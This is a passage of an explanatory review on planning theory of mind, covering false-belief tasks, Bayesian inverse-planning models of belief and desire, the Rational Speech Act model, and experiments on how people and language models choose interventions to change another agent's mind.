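# Probabilistic theory of mind and whether language models can plan to change another agent's mental states

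## What it means to model a mind in order to change it

Theory of mind is the ability to understand an agent's behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. A passenger who sees a pedestrian step off the kerb while looking at her phone will guess that she has not noticed the car and will keep walking. This is attribution, which means inferring or reporting another agent's mental states, or predicting its behaviour from them, without acting on the result. The driver might sound the horn, expecting her to look up, see the car and stop. This is an intervention, an action meant to change another agent's mental state and often, through that state, its behaviour. Most drivers probably sound the horn out of habit, but a driver who first considered how it would change what the pedestrian believes and does would be using planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model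 of another agent's mind to choose interventions on it.

Psychologists have studied how people attribute mental states to others far more than how people change them, and researchers drew most of their early tests of large language models from that work. The difference matters in practice because, as Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, these models already serve as educators, therapists and companions. A model could describe a user's beliefs correctly and still say the wrong thing when trying to change one, and it could also change many people's beliefs without representing what those people think.

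The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) work with a chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high or lay outside his cage, then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that she recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it.

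They also considered that Sarah might have understood the actor's purpose without inferring anything about his knowledge. That possibility depends on a distinction between informational and motivational states. An informational state is what an agent knows or believes, whether true or false. A motivational state is what an agent wants or values, and how much. Neither alone predicts much about what an agent will do. For example, someone who knows it is raining takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet.

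### The false-belief task

An observer can predict another's actions correctly without any grasp of beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others raised this problem in reply to Premack and Woodruff, and Bloom and German (2000) explain it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If there is chocolate in a basket and somebody starts searching for food, an observer can expect her to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Predictions based on her belief differ from predictions based on the facts only when her belief is false. Experimenters therefore use the false-belief task, in which they ask what a character will think or do when the character's belief is out of date.

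Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the task in 1983. The version that became standard comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). A doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at first, to check that the child followed the story.

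Of 27 preschool children with no diagnosis, whose mean age was four years and five months, 23 passed both trials. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children, although every child answered the control questions correctly. The autistic children who failed consistently pointed to the marble's real location, which on the second trial was the experimenter's pocket, so they were not guessing at random.

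Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the children who passed had predicted the doll's behaviour from the doll's belief, but the score does not establish this. Children who answer from where the marble is now will fail, but they can pass by answering from where it was earlier. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that would let a child pass both trials: "people look for things where they last saw them". The rule connects two observable events, Sally putting the marble in the basket and Sally searching there, without referring to her belief or explaining why she searches. This is not evidence that children follow such a rule, but it means that a pass leaves open whether they reasoned about Sally's belief.

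Failing the marble test is also hard to interpret. Three-year-olds usually fail it, but Bloom and German note that they also fail a similar task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. And children too young to pass the marble test already take account of what others know when they want something. Bloom and German cite a 1996 study by O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw an attractive toy put on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured to its place more often if the parent had been absent. This is an early case of disclosure, which means giving another agent a specific piece of information. A simple rule, such as saying more to someone who has been away, might also explain the result, but the result still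 casts some doubt on the idea that children must pass the marble test before they can make use of what other people know.

### Grace, Harold and the food truck

In *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue that prediction is only part of what theory of mind is for. They compare treating it as a device for prediction to treating a theory of cooking as a way to guess what is about to come out of the kitchen. Their article is a review, and its argument is mostly conceptual, developed through one extended example.

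Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning he saw it in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace knows all this and can predict that he will walk north and be disappointed. She might reason that Harold believes the truck is in the north lot because he saw it there, and that this belief, together with his desire for Lebanese food, will lead him to plan to go north. Or she might merely have noticed over the months that when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both methods lead to the same prediction, and they differ only in unfamiliar circumstances. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty lot, but to predict how he would react to finding a gorilla there, she would have to reason about his beliefs and desires.

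Now suppose that Grace wants Harold to get his lunch. She needs to know which of her own actions would bring him to the south lot, and she can't learn this just from a list of what usually happens before he goes there. Ho and colleagues base this point on a distinction from the study of causation. A causal model specifies what would happen to one variable if somebody changed another from outside. An associative model, which they call a predictive model, records which observations go together, so it supports prediction but is not enough by itself for choosing interventions. For example, an alarm clock may predict when the newspaper arrives, but setting the alarm earlier doesn't make the paper come sooner.

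The same holds for Harold. Suppose he uses the south door of the building only when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door then predicts very well where he is going. But if Grace urges him to leave by the south door today, he will step outside and turn north again, because his belief led him to choose that door on the other days, and using it now doesn't correct his belief. Grace would do better to have him look out of the south window. Seeing the truck would correct his belief, and the corrected belief, together with a desire he already has, would lead him south. Grace finds this plan by asking what causes Harold to go where he goes, and then what would change those causes.

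Ho and colleagues add a constraint: Luke, who shares the office, must not find out where the truck is, so Grace cannot announce it. Instead she tells Harold, in Luke's hearing, that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men now believe this, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes to the lot, where he finds the truck. People don't ordinarily find food trucks by hearing about T-shirts, and Grace could not have learned from past lunches to mention them. Her plan depends on the two men wanting different things and on a sequence of events that would almost certainly never happen without her.

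People also influence one another without using a model. A habit, in Ho and colleagues' sense, is an action that someone chooses because it has brought reward in similar situations. If Harold smiles every time Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may come to use the phrase more around him without considering what he thinks or feels. Computer scientists call the corresponding procedure model-free reinforcement learning, and have used it to train neural networks to perform complex tasks. Because a habit doesn't involve predicting an action's consequences, people can keep acting out of habit after they stop wanting the results.

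An associative model lets Grace predict what Harold will do but gives her no basis for choosing an action, while her habits choose actions without letting her predict anything. A causal model of his mind lets her do both, but it takes more computation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) makes a similar point about machine learning, where a network trained only to forecast behaviour, with no representation of beliefs and desires, supports prediction "but not interpretation or planning".

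The division is less clean than the examples suggest. Suppose that Grace had told Harold the truck's location on a hundred days chosen by coin toss, and had noted each time where he went. She could learn from her notes that telling him works, even though they contained nothing about beliefs. Correlations between one's own freely chosen actions and other people's responses are evidence about interventions. So the argument is strongest where no such record exists. Ho and colleagues assume that the sequence has never come up before when they argue that a non-causal model would be unlikely to generate the T-shirt lie. This condition is hard to check for language models, since their training text is full of people informing, persuading and deceiving one another, often with the outcome included.

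A good causal model of Harold also has to account for his habits. If he walks north every day without thinking, correcting his belief may not be enough to turn him round. People seem to allow for habits in others. In *Plans, habits, and theory of mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) found across a series of studies that people's interpretations of others' behaviour are sensitive to factors that shift the balance between habitual and planned action.

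There is less evidence that people actually use the same model to predict and to plan. Ho and colleagues cite neuroimaging studies in which the temporo-parietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex are active both when people read stories that depend on what a character thinks and when they choose words or deceptive clues while considering someone else's thoughts. This overlap is consistent with a shared model but doesn't prove that one exists. Ho and colleagues also describe direct comparisons of prediction and intervention as understudied, and note that the intervention tasks in this research typically gave people only a narrow range of goals and actions.

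### Why planning is harder than predicting

Grace can predict by fixing what she has observed, running her model forward once and taking the most likely result. To plan, she starts from an outcome that would be unlikely if nobody did anything, so she has to run the model many times, with a different action each time, until she finds one that leads to it. She also has to remember the candidate actions, with some estimate of how good each is, to compare them.

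The main difficulty is the number of options. Grace could email Harold, show him a picture of the truck, get it onto the evening news, pay him to go south, send his grandmother there, or tell him that the Lebanese truck has gone bankrupt. In a conversation the possibilities multiply with every turn: ten possible remarks at each of five turns make 100,000 sequences, too many for anyone to work through. Ho and colleagues suggest that people use memory to bring a few promising options to mind, often ones that have worked before, and then discard those that break the constraints of the case. Because of Luke, Grace should rule out "tell Harold the truth" without considering variants of it.

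Ho and colleagues argue that the search also goes better with an abstract model, one that groups together cases that differ in detail. "Harold wants Lebanese" leaves out whether he craves it or mildly prefers it, and whether the attraction is the food or the service. Leaving out these details lets Grace see at once that feeding him pizza and telling him that the truck's food is poisoned are the same kind of move for her purposes, since either would remove the desire. Work on video games supports the general point. Systems that predicted the game in fine detail could not plan more than a few steps ahead, while successful later ones, such as MuZero, learned representations that keep only what matters for choosing actions.

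They also want the model to be structured, with parts that combine according to rules. Harold's belief about the truck, his desire for lunch and his plan to walk north are separate pieces, so Grace can work on one while leaving the others alone. She can also break her goal of making him happy into subgoals, such as correcting his belief.

Researchers usually write down a theory of mind as a network of causes, with belief and desire leading to action. The best-known models of this type, called Bayesian theory of mind, infer beliefs and desires from behaviour by assuming that the agent acts roughly rationally and applying Bayes' rule. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) object that each such network has a fixed number of parts and describes a particular agent in a particular situation. If Luke comes into the office, Grace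 needs a different network. She must therefore carry something more general from one situation to the next, from which she can build a new model on the spot, as a physicist uses the same mechanics to draw a new diagram of forces for each problem. Chandra and colleagues propose that what she carries over resembles a small programming language with words such as "knows" and "wants" built in.

So far, Grace has had the advantage of knowing what Harold believes and wants. A planner who doesn't know this about another agent must start with elicitation, which means asking or acting to find out. In an example from Moore and colleagues, someone hoping to talk a friend into a vegan diet would benefit from knowing whether the friend values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. Choosing what to ask also takes planning, since an answer is useful only if it would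 change what the persuader says next. Moore and colleagues built a persuasion game, MindGames, that separates elicitation from the rest of the task. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and values in the Revealed condition, but has to find them out in the Hidden condition. In the MindGames papers, questions asked for this purpose count as "appeals".

### What a test can leave out

Moore and colleagues drew on Ho, Saxe and Cushman in 2025 to make three criticisms of classic theory-of-mind tasks, each of which provides a contrast for sorting tests. For representation, the contrast is whether success requires a causal understanding of mental states or only an associative one. For context, it is whether the test-taker participates in the interaction or watches it. For function, it is whether the test-taker must intervene on a mind or predict what it will lead to. In the task about Sally's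 marble, a spectator makes a prediction, and association is enough to succeed. Grace participates and intervenes, and her T-shirt plan is hard to explain without a causal model.

Some tests meet only some of the three demands. In one task for small children, an experimenter struggles to open one of two boxes and the child can help him get a toy. The child takes part and acts, but Moore and colleagues judge that such tasks do not target a causal understanding of the experimenter's mind. In the "strange stories" task, people must cite mental states as reasons or causes to explain why a character bluffed or spoke sarcastically, but they only read about the character. Persuasion tasks for children come closest to meeting all the demands, because the child has to pick an argument that fits the listener's beliefs and preferences. However, these tasks typically make the child choose among only a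 few arguments, so they are too easy to distinguish between adults.

People do not spend their days planning like Grace. Premack and Woodruff already accepted that expectations come from association in highly familiar situations, and reserved theory for novel ones. Ho and colleagues go further, holding that associative models and habits suffice for many everyday problems. Habit plausibly accounts for a large share of the actions by which people influence each other. People say "good morning" by reflex. Even a carefully chosen sentence consists partly of predictable words, and considering one's audience can itself become automatic with enough practice. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it without planning. Planning is slow and effortful, and it is most useful when someone pursues a goal for the first time or meets a new constraint, as when repairing a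 breach of trust or giving critical feedback.

This concession makes the ability hard to test for. Ho and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether a person who influenced someone else did so through theory of mind or habit. An experimenter can at least make habit an unlikely explanation by changing what the target knows and wants each round, and by adding a constraint that, like Luke, keeps the obvious move from working.

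## The probabilistic model, from inference to intervention

To judge how well someone planned, an experimenter needs to know how well anyone could have done with the same information. Probability theory provides this benchmark by defining an ideal planner, which first infers another agent's probable beliefs and desires from its behaviour, then compares the available actions by how likely each is to achieve the planner's goal. In a small enough example, this takes only multiplication and addition.

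This morning, Grace doesn't know what Harold wants for lunch. She gives Lebanese food and pizza a probability of 0.5 each. She thinks he probably believes the Lebanese truck is in the north lot (0.8) rather than the south lot (0.2). She treats his appetite and his belief as independent, meaning that learning one would not change her estimate of the other, so the probability that he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is in the north lot is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The pizza shop Harold knows is to the north. The truck is actually in the south lot, and so is a new pizza stall he hasn't heard of.

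### From beliefs and desires to actions

Grace first needs a forward model, a rule that tells her how likely Harold is to do something if he has certain beliefs and desires. The usual choice starts from expected utility, which is how much an agent values each possible outcome of an action, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that outcome is. Desires supply the values and beliefs supply the weights. For an action a, beliefs b and desires d, the rule is

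P(a | b, d) ∝ exp(β · U(a; b, d))

The left side is the probability of a given b and d, and U is the expected utility. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Grace calculates the right side for every action open to Harold, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Computer scientists call this rule softmax. The number β sets how reliably Harold picks the better action. Suppose that heading towards the food he wants is worth 1 to him and heading the other way is worth 0. With β = 2.2 the two results are about 9 and 1, so he goes the right way with probability 0.9. With β = 0 he is equally likely to go either way, and with β = 5 he goes the wrong way less than 1% of the time.

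So Harold walks north with probability 0.9 if he wants pizza, or if he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is north. If he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is south, he walks north with probability 0.1. The model allows for error because people get distracted and take detours. An observer who expected perfect choices would have to treat detours as impossible and could not explain one.

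The 0.8 in this example measures Grace's uncertainty about what Harold believes. Harold may also be uncertain, so the full models represent his belief as a set of probabilities. If he wanted Lebanese food and was 70% sure of the north lot, going north would have an expected utility of 0.7 and going south 0.3. With the same β, he would go north about 71% of the time.

### From actions back to beliefs and desires

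Now Grace sees Harold set off north. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise her estimates:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) · P(b, d)

For each combination of belief and desire, she multiplies the probability she gave it beforehand by the probability that a person in that state would do what Harold did, and again divides by the total.

| Harold's state of mind | Before | Chance of walking north | Product | After |
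|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Lebanese, believes truck is north | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Wants Lebanese, believes truck is south | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wants pizza, whatever he believes | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The products add up to 0.82, the prior probability that he would walk north. Grace has learned very little from his first steps about what he wants, since the probability of pizza has only risen from 0.50 to 0.55, but she can almost rule out that he wants Lebanese food and doesn't believe the truck is north. Her estimates of what he wants and what he believes now depend on each other. She thinks he believes the truck is north with probability 0.88. This would rise to 0.97 if she learned that he wanted Lebanese food, and fall to 0.8 if she learned that he wanted pizza, because a person who wanted pizza would go north anyway.

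Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave this method its name in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They compare it to vision, which reverses computer graphics by working back from an image to the scene. Similarly, an observer reverses planning by working back from an agent's actions to its goals. Their models inferred only goals, and assumed that the agent could see its whole environment. The researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the dot went round a wall despite a gap in it, people became less inclined to think it was heading for the goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. This is what one would expect if they assumed the dot was choosing efficient routes.

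*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later added beliefs to the experiments, using the food trucks that Ho, Saxe and Cushman would borrow for Harold. In its animations, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots, only one of which he can see from the door. In one animation, he walks past a Korean truck, rounds the building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he had wanted Mexican food most and had set out believing that the Mexican truck was round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so viewers could not have inferred this from where he ended up.

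Their model, Bayesian theory of mind, extends the rule above by spelling out where beliefs come from:

P(mind, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

Read from right to left, the model describes a student who starts with some beliefs and desires in some situation, sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs accordingly, and then acts by the softmax rule. Somebody could intervene at each step. Grace can change Harold's percept by getting him to look out of the south window, or change his belief directly by telling him something.

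In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw only the path of an agent searching for the best open food cart, and had to work out where three carts stood. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of their model and three simpler ones. In one, the agent always knew the truth. In another, walking took the agent no effort. The third had no mental states and mapped features of the motion, such as moving towards a truck, directly onto ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The researchers fitted each model's parameters to some scenarios and tested it on the rest.

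| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model does well throughout, but the figures for beliefs don't show that people needed it, since the motion cues predicted those ratings just as closely. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions bunched into two clusters, with little variation within each. They also had to fit 48 new weights for the cart experiment, where the cue model did much worse. The full model's high figure for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within each type, people's ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions were almost unrelated to them. The researchers also left out five scenarios in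 which the agent's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so the test covers only the kind of behaviour the model is built to explain.

Still, this is fairly strong evidence that people combine beliefs, desires and effort when they interpret simple movements. It is only evidence about attribution, however, because the viewers just watched and were not asked how to get the student to a different truck.

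### Choosing an intervention

Grace wants Harold to go south. He is a few steps away, and she has time to call out one fact. We assume that he stops, listens, and chooses his direction again by the same rule as before. If she tells him a fact about the food he wants, south becomes the better direction and he goes south with probability 0.9. A fact about the other food does not change his probability of going south.

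Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the general rule for a choice like this. A rational agent picks the action x with the highest expected utility:

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(x)) · U(y), summed over the possible outcomes y

The expression do(x) means that the agent brings x about rather than observes it. Grace cares only about whether Harold goes south, so she can set U at 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. The expected utility of a remark is then the probability that he goes south if she makes it.

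If she keeps quiet, he turns south with probability 0.11. If she tells him that the truck is in the south lot, he turns south with probability 0.9 if he wants Lebanese food (0.45 in total) and 0.1 if he wants pizza (0.55), so the overall probability is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.46. If she tells him about the pizza stall, the probability is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.55. The last term covers the case where Harold wants Lebanese food and already believes the truck is south, so he is likely to turn south anyway.

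She should therefore mention the stall, even though doing so won't correct Harold's belief about the truck, which she is 88% sure is wrong. Knowing that someone has a false belief is useful to a planner only if the belief stops that person from doing what the planner wants.

### Why doing differs from seeing

Grace could be misled if she consulted past experience instead of the model. Suppose an office diary covers many days when the truck was in the south lot, and Harold wanted Lebanese food on half of them and pizza on the other half. His colleagues told him about the truck on nine in ten of the Lebanese days, because he had been asking about it, and on one in ten of the pizza days. As before, he goes south with probability 0.9 if he wants Lebanese food and has heard the news, and with probability 0.1 if he wants pizza. Nine tenths of the days when somebody told him were therefore Lebanese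 days, and he went south on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the days when he was told.

Now suppose Grace tells Harold about the truck on a day chosen at random. He wants Lebanese food with probability 0.5, so the probability that he goes south is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is P(south | do(tell)), the quantity Grace needs, whereas the diary gives P(south | told) = 0.82. The diary's figure is higher because Harold was more likely to hear about the truck on days when he already wanted Lebanese food, while Grace's choice of day doesn't depend on what he wants.

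The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Observing an event gives information about its causes. Intervening on a variable overrides its usual causes, so one deletes the arrows into it and keeps the others. In Harold's diagram, Grace's decision removes the arrow from his appetite to his colleagues' telling him. The arrow from what he hears to where he walks remains, and Grace is relying on it.

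Grace could still get the right answer from the diary if it recorded what Harold wanted each day. She would look at Lebanese days and pizza days separately, find success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and weight them by how common each kind of day is, which gives the correct 0.5. Pearl worked out a test, the back-door criterion, for when this kind of correction is enough. But Grace has to know already that appetite influences both what people say to Harold and where he goes, because she can't learn that from the diary. Records of human conversation in general probably have this problem, since people usually choose their arguments with a particular listener in mind. It would affect any person or language model that learned persuasion from transcripts alone.

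The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, with numbers. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. On days when she eats one, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65, and on other days it is about 0.12, so she would give up bananas if she followed a decision rule based on observed frequencies. But if she intervenes on whether she eats one, the chance is 0.26 either way, so she has no reason to give them up.

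Some philosophers doubt that decision theory needs a special notion of intervention. In the encyclopedia's reconstruction, they argue that someone deliberating knows she is about to intervene. Cheryl should therefore already leave the arrow from deficiency to banana out of her model, and ordinary conditional probabilities then give the right answer. These philosophers may well be right, but Grace still needs the causal knowledge in question, because to condition on "I tell him, for reasons that have nothing to do with his appetite" she must know which of the usual connections her decision has cut.

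A program that helps people must also distinguish its own actions from theirs. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) describes a system that guesses a user's plan so that it can assist. The model can explain any action as either the user's or the system's. The system's own actions are no evidence about the user's plan, but they can still change what the user does next.

### The value of asking first

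Grace's best remark gets Harold to go south with probability 0.55, mostly because she doesn't know what he wants. Suppose she can ask him one question before sharing her one fact, and he answers truthfully. If he says Lebanese, she mentions the truck, and if he says pizza, she mentions the stall. Either way, he goes south with probability 0.9.

The value of asking is the difference between what a planner can expect with the answer and without it:

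value of asking = Σ P(answer) · [best EU given that answer] − [best EU without asking]

Here that is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.9 − 0.55, or about 0.35. If the delay and bother of asking reduce her utility by less than that, Grace should ask. She must work this out before she hears the answer, so she has to imagine each possible reply and what she would do after it.

She might instead ask Harold where he thinks the truck is. If he says north, which she expects with probability 0.88, Lebanese and pizza are equally likely, and each remark works half the time. If he says south, mentioning the stall is much more likely to work. Mentioning the stall is at least as good as the other remark whichever answer he gives, so the question would teach her something about Harold's mind but leave her chance of success at 0.55.

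The gain from asking also depends on how reliable the answers are and how much she can say. If Harold's answers were right only four times in five, asking would raise her chance to about 0.74 instead of 0.9. If she could pass on both facts, she would have a 0.9 chance without asking anything. Asking helps most when the planner can say only a little or would do harm by saying too much.

With more turns available, the planner must also decide when to stop asking questions. In Moore and colleagues' Hidden condition, persuaders have to judge whether their picture of the target is detailed enough to act on. By the formula, they should keep asking as long as the value of some question, or series of questions, exceeds its cost. A series can be worth asking even when its first question would be useless alone, so the calculation is much harder than Grace's.

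The model can predict that an agent will seek information without giving the agent a separate goal of finding things out. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall hiding the far parking spot had a window in it, their model would in some cases predict that the student walks to the window first, because looking is the easiest way to get a good lunch.

### Speech as an intervention

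So far Grace's sentences have done their work automatically. How does a speaker choose words, given that a listener has to interpret them? The best-known answer of this kind is the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its core, a speaker who chooses an utterance u to convey a state of the world s:

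Speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log Listener(s | u) − cost(u)])

This is the softmax rule again, with α in place of β. Listener(s | u) is the probability that someone who takes u literally would give to the true state, so the speaker prefers words that lead the listener to the truth and take little effort to say.

Suppose that Grace only wants Harold to know where the truck is. He thinks it is equally likely to be in the north, south or east lot. "It's in the south lot" would make a literal listener certain, while "It isn't in the north lot" would leave him assigning the south lot a probability of one half. With α = 1 and no costs, Grace picks the precise sentence two times in three, and with α = 4 about 94% of the time. If the precise sentence were longer and cost 0.7 more, then at α = 1 she would be almost indifferent between them.

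A listener can in turn reason about the speaker. In Frank and Goodman's example, a speaker uses a single word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Taken literally, "blue" fits the first two equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so a listener who considers this assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the circle. Grace could use such reasoning to tip off Harold even when her officemate Luke can hear. Ho and colleagues observe that this would be easier if Harold could guess what she was trying to do, since he would then look for a reason behind an odd remark.

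Actions can communicate in the same way. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) concerns robots that choose movements that make their goals clear to a person watching. To plan such a movement, the robot has to estimate how the observer will interpret it, which requires a model of the observer's model of the robot.

Unlike Grace, the basic speaker could not tell the lie about free T-shirts. A false sentence gives the true state a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never says it. The speaker also aims at the listener's beliefs, while Grace cares about where Harold walks. Modeling her requires a different goal, such as the probability that he goes south after hearing the sentence. Researchers have made changes of this kind. In an example from Ho and colleagues, Harold asks Grace whether she likes Lebanese food, which she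 doesn't. Calling it "excellent" would mislead him and "terrible" might hurt him, so she says "not bad". Versions of the model in which the speaker also cares about the listener's feelings capture that choice.

*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) credits Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller with observing that the model's most limiting idealisation is that speakers are cooperative, and adds a parameter for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. Economists study the sender's side of the problem using Bayesian persuasion, in which a self-interested sender chooses what evidence a rational receiver sees.

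### Limits

Everything above depends on Harold being roughly rational. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, says that the theory requires only that observers expect people to act rationally, not that people always do. That works for explaining how observers judge others, but Grace needs to know what Harold will actually do. Suppose there is one chance in three that he is walking north out of habit and won't take in what she says, so that he turns south with probability only 0.1. Asking and then telling would then work with probability 0.63 instead of 0.9. Lowering β would not describe this properly, because it spreads errors over all the alternatives, whereas a habit always favours the same one. Baker and colleagues suspect that people are most nearly rational when moving through space towards things like food, and that observers over-attribute rationality elsewhere. If so, their experiments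 tested the model where it was most likely to be true.

The calculation also grows very quickly. Grace's table had three rows, and she had two facts to choose between. With twenty beliefs that Harold might or might not hold, there would be more than a million combinations, and she would have to work out what he would do in each one for everything she might say. Finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states. The cart experiment needed only 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might take shortcuts, such as estimating desires while holding beliefs fixed and then estimating beliefs while holding desires fixed, and that neural networks could learn to produce quick approximate answers. Some recent programs use a language model for parts of the inference.

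Deciding which possibilities to consider may be the hardest part to automate. Grace's three probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the rows is true. If Harold is going north to post a letter, she will become steadily more confident in a false explanation involving lunch, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a possibility she left out. Baker and colleagues open their maze study with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed goal has to conclude that she is behaving erratically. If the observer allows goals to change, she may have changed her mind, and if the observer allows errands, she may have just dropped off a letter. In their first experiment, the model with changing goals matched people's judgments best. But the researchers had told viewers that each agent was heading for a goal and had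 marked the candidates A, B and C on the screen.

Grace has to draw up the list of possibilities herself. Asking "Lebanese or pizza?" can only help her choose among those already on it. "Where are you off to?" might bring an answer she never thought of, but the formula for the value of asking leaves out that benefit because it includes only answers to which she has already given a probability.

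## Experiments on how people plan to change minds

The people in the food-truck experiments only watched the student. In two studies from 2024, researchers asked people to choose interventions and compared their choices with the predictions of a causal model of the mind. Older research looks at how children argue with their parents.

### Causing an action and preventing one

Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, start from the idea that people act only when they have both a relevant belief and a relevant desire. Someone goes to the post office if she thinks it is open and has something to send. Getting her to go when neither is true requires changing both, whereas keeping her away requires changing only one, for example by telling her that the post office is closed or by posting her parcel for her. Someone who plans with this causal model should therefore change both states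 more often when trying to cause an action than when trying to prevent one.

The researchers tested this with animated stories about animals and snacks. In one, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas. When the participant's aim is to cause an action, the bananas are in a basket and she has to get the monkey to go to a chair. If she only puts grapes on the chair, the monkey will know about them but still prefer the bananas. If she only takes the bananas away, the monkey will want grapes but have no reason to look for them on the chair. When her aim is to prevent an action, the monkey is on the chair with the grapes and she has to get it off. Either removing the grapes or putting bananas in the basket should be enough.

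Each participant saw two stories of each kind and chose between two advisers. Bert always said that the participant had to do two things. Ernie always said that one was enough, and the action he recommended changed the belief in some stories and the desire in others. The table gives the share of choices that went to Bert.

| Participants | To cause an action | To prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% |
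| 42 children aged 8–10 | 94% | 63% |
| 42 children aged 5–7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children distinguished between the two goals, but younger children did not. This ability develops late, considering that children usually start to pass the false-belief task between the ages of four and five.

But the younger children's answers may be reasonable. Suppose each change works with probability 0.8, independently of the other. A participant who wants to cause an action succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if she makes both changes, and fails if she makes only one. If she wants to prevent an action, she succeeds with probability 0.8 if she makes one change, and 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 if she makes both. The second change carries no penalty, so she should make both whatever her goal. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason why adults chose Bert so often when one action would have been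 enough. It could also explain why the younger children chose him three times in four.

A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. Another 42 children aged five to seven heard a single plan and only had to say whether it would work. They correctly expected that changing one state would prevent an action more often than it would cause one. But they did not expect changing both to cause an action more often than changing one would. The researchers suspect that children of this age struggle to imagine a belief and a desire changing at the same time.

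It is less clear whether the adults were thinking about beliefs. They could have answered correctly in every story by using a rule about food and places, "the monkey goes to the best snack it can get", because the monkey always knows where the food is. Researchers invented the false-belief task to avoid this problem. If someone took the bananas while the monkey was looking away, the rule would wrongly predict that the monkey ignores the basket. The rule is still causal, since a participant can use it to predict what will happen if she moves the grapes. The study is therefore better evidence that people plan by thinking about causes than that they think about mental states as causes.

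In the prevention stories, adults chose Bert 64% of the time when Ernie proposed to change only the belief, but 42% when he proposed to change only the desire. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to their design, in which the two actions differed in more than the mental state they changed. Bananas in the basket give the monkey somewhere else to go, whereas a monkey whose grapes have vanished might stay on the chair.

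### Choosing what someone will feel

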